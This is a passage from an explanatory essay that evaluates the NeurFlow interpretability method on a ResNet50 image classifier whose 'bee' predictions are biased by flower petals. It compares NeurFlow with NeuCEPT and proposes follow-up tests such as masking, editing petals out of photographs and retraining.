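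Cropping gives some evidence for the names. If a small patch shows only petals and still activates the petal group strongly, a green background outside the patch cannot be the reason. This evidence would be stronger if the researchers reported how many of the top patches contain petals and no green. Units in late layers often respond most to large patches, which are more likely to contain both petals and green.

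Masking therefore gives causal evidence only that the units affect the prediction. The evidence that petals activate the units still depends on which features appear together in photographs, which is the weakness that Cao and colleagues saw in the captions. Nobody removed the petals from a photograph to see whether the "bee" logit fell.

### The comparison with NeuCEPT

Cao and colleagues also compared NeurFlow with NeuCEPT on three classes, using 16 units from layer4.2 for each method. For each method, they masked the two groups that scored highest on a misclassified image.

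| Class | Top logit-drop images | Effect of masking on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bald eagle | Closer to the gallery for NeurFlow | Large for NeurFlow, none for NeuCEPT |
| Great white shark | Closer to the gallery for NeurFlow | Large for NeurFlow, none for NeuCEPT |
| Bee | Similar to the gallery for both | Both methods changed it |

For eagles and sharks, masking NeurFlow's groups had a larger effect with fewer units. This is good evidence of greater influence, since masking fewer units would normally have less effect. But NeurFlow selects units for this kind of influence. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues found that knockoffs, the statistical method behind NeuCEPT, were poor at ranking units by how much removing them changed a target unit's top patches.

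The comparison also shows that the logit-drop check can fail, even in the last block. For eagles and sharks, NeuCEPT's images matched their galleries less well. The evidence is narrow because the figure captions give only one pair of groups in each class as an example.

For the class "bee", NeurFlow had no clear advantage over NeuCEPT. NeuCEPT's groups also changed the prediction, and the images with the largest logit drops also resembled the gallery. If the two methods chose different units, then different groupings can pass the same checks, so passing them gives little reason to prefer NeurFlow's account of the class.

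For eagles and sharks, NeuCEPT's groups had the highest activation scores on the image, yet masking them had no effect on the probabilities. A high score for a group is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses it. The high petal scores of the false positives matter only because masking the petal group also changed the predictions.

### Limitations that Cao and colleagues acknowledge

Cao and colleagues name two main limitations. The first is that NeurFlow relies on top patches. For the petal group, this means we don't know what the units do on photographs that activate them only moderately, which may include many of the photographs the classifier gets wrong.

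The second is that they studied mainly convolutional networks. They suggest NeurFlow could work on other designs if researchers first define a unit, such as an attention head, and then select and group the units as before. They leave this to future work.

The flower bias first appeared in the image network of the classifier that Kim and colleagues studied. That network is largely convolutional, so a researcher could adapt NeurFlow to it. However, it ends in an attention layer instead of a simple average, so it would be harder to predict from the activations alone which images have the largest logit drops.

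### Tests that would complete the case

The following tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. *Recalculate the contributions.* From the saved activations and weights, a researcher can work out what each group adds to every logit on every false positive. This takes minutes. A person should also check whether any of the photographs really shows a bee. The case needs masking the petal group to restore the correct label on most of the genuine mistakes, and masking the "bee" group to do much less when there is no bee.

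2. *Score photographs from other classes.* Running the classifier on all 50,000 validation photographs is cheap, but people would need several hours to label a few hundred of them without seeing the scores. The sample should include petals without a green background, green backgrounds without petals, and other pink objects. The petal group should be active on most of the first kind and on few of the other two.

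3. *Mask a petal group in an earlier layer.* The labels from the second test make this mostly a matter of computing time. The researcher would compare photographs that activate the group about equally, and use another group of similar importance as a control. The drop in the "bee" logit should be larger on photographs with petals, and the control group should not show the same difference.

4. *Look for the bias in new photographs of ants.* The training photographs won't do, because this ResNet50 learned their labels. The main cost is collecting perhaps 200 ants on flowers and 200 elsewhere. Captions are cheap: Kim and colleagues captioned 19,867 images in about half an hour on one graphics card, a rate at which 400 would take less than a minute. If the classifier labelled 20% of the ants on flowers "bee" and 10% of the others, the difference would be nearly three standard errors.

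5. *Edit the petals out.* This takes longer because people have to inspect every edit. The "bee" logit should fall further than it does when the editor removes a leaf of the same size. Multiplying each unit's fall in activation by its weight shows how much of the drop passed through the petal group, and this should be most of it. Adding flowers to photographs of ants should have the opposite effect.

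6. *Retrain the classifier.* A researcher could add ants on flowers to the training photographs, or give the existing ones more weight. Kim and colleagues used their keywords to retrain a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, and accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.7%. They did not try this for ants and bees. If the training photographs cause the bias, the new classifier should mistake fewer ants on flowers for bees. The researcher would have to run NeurFlow again, because the units that respond to petals may be different after retraining.
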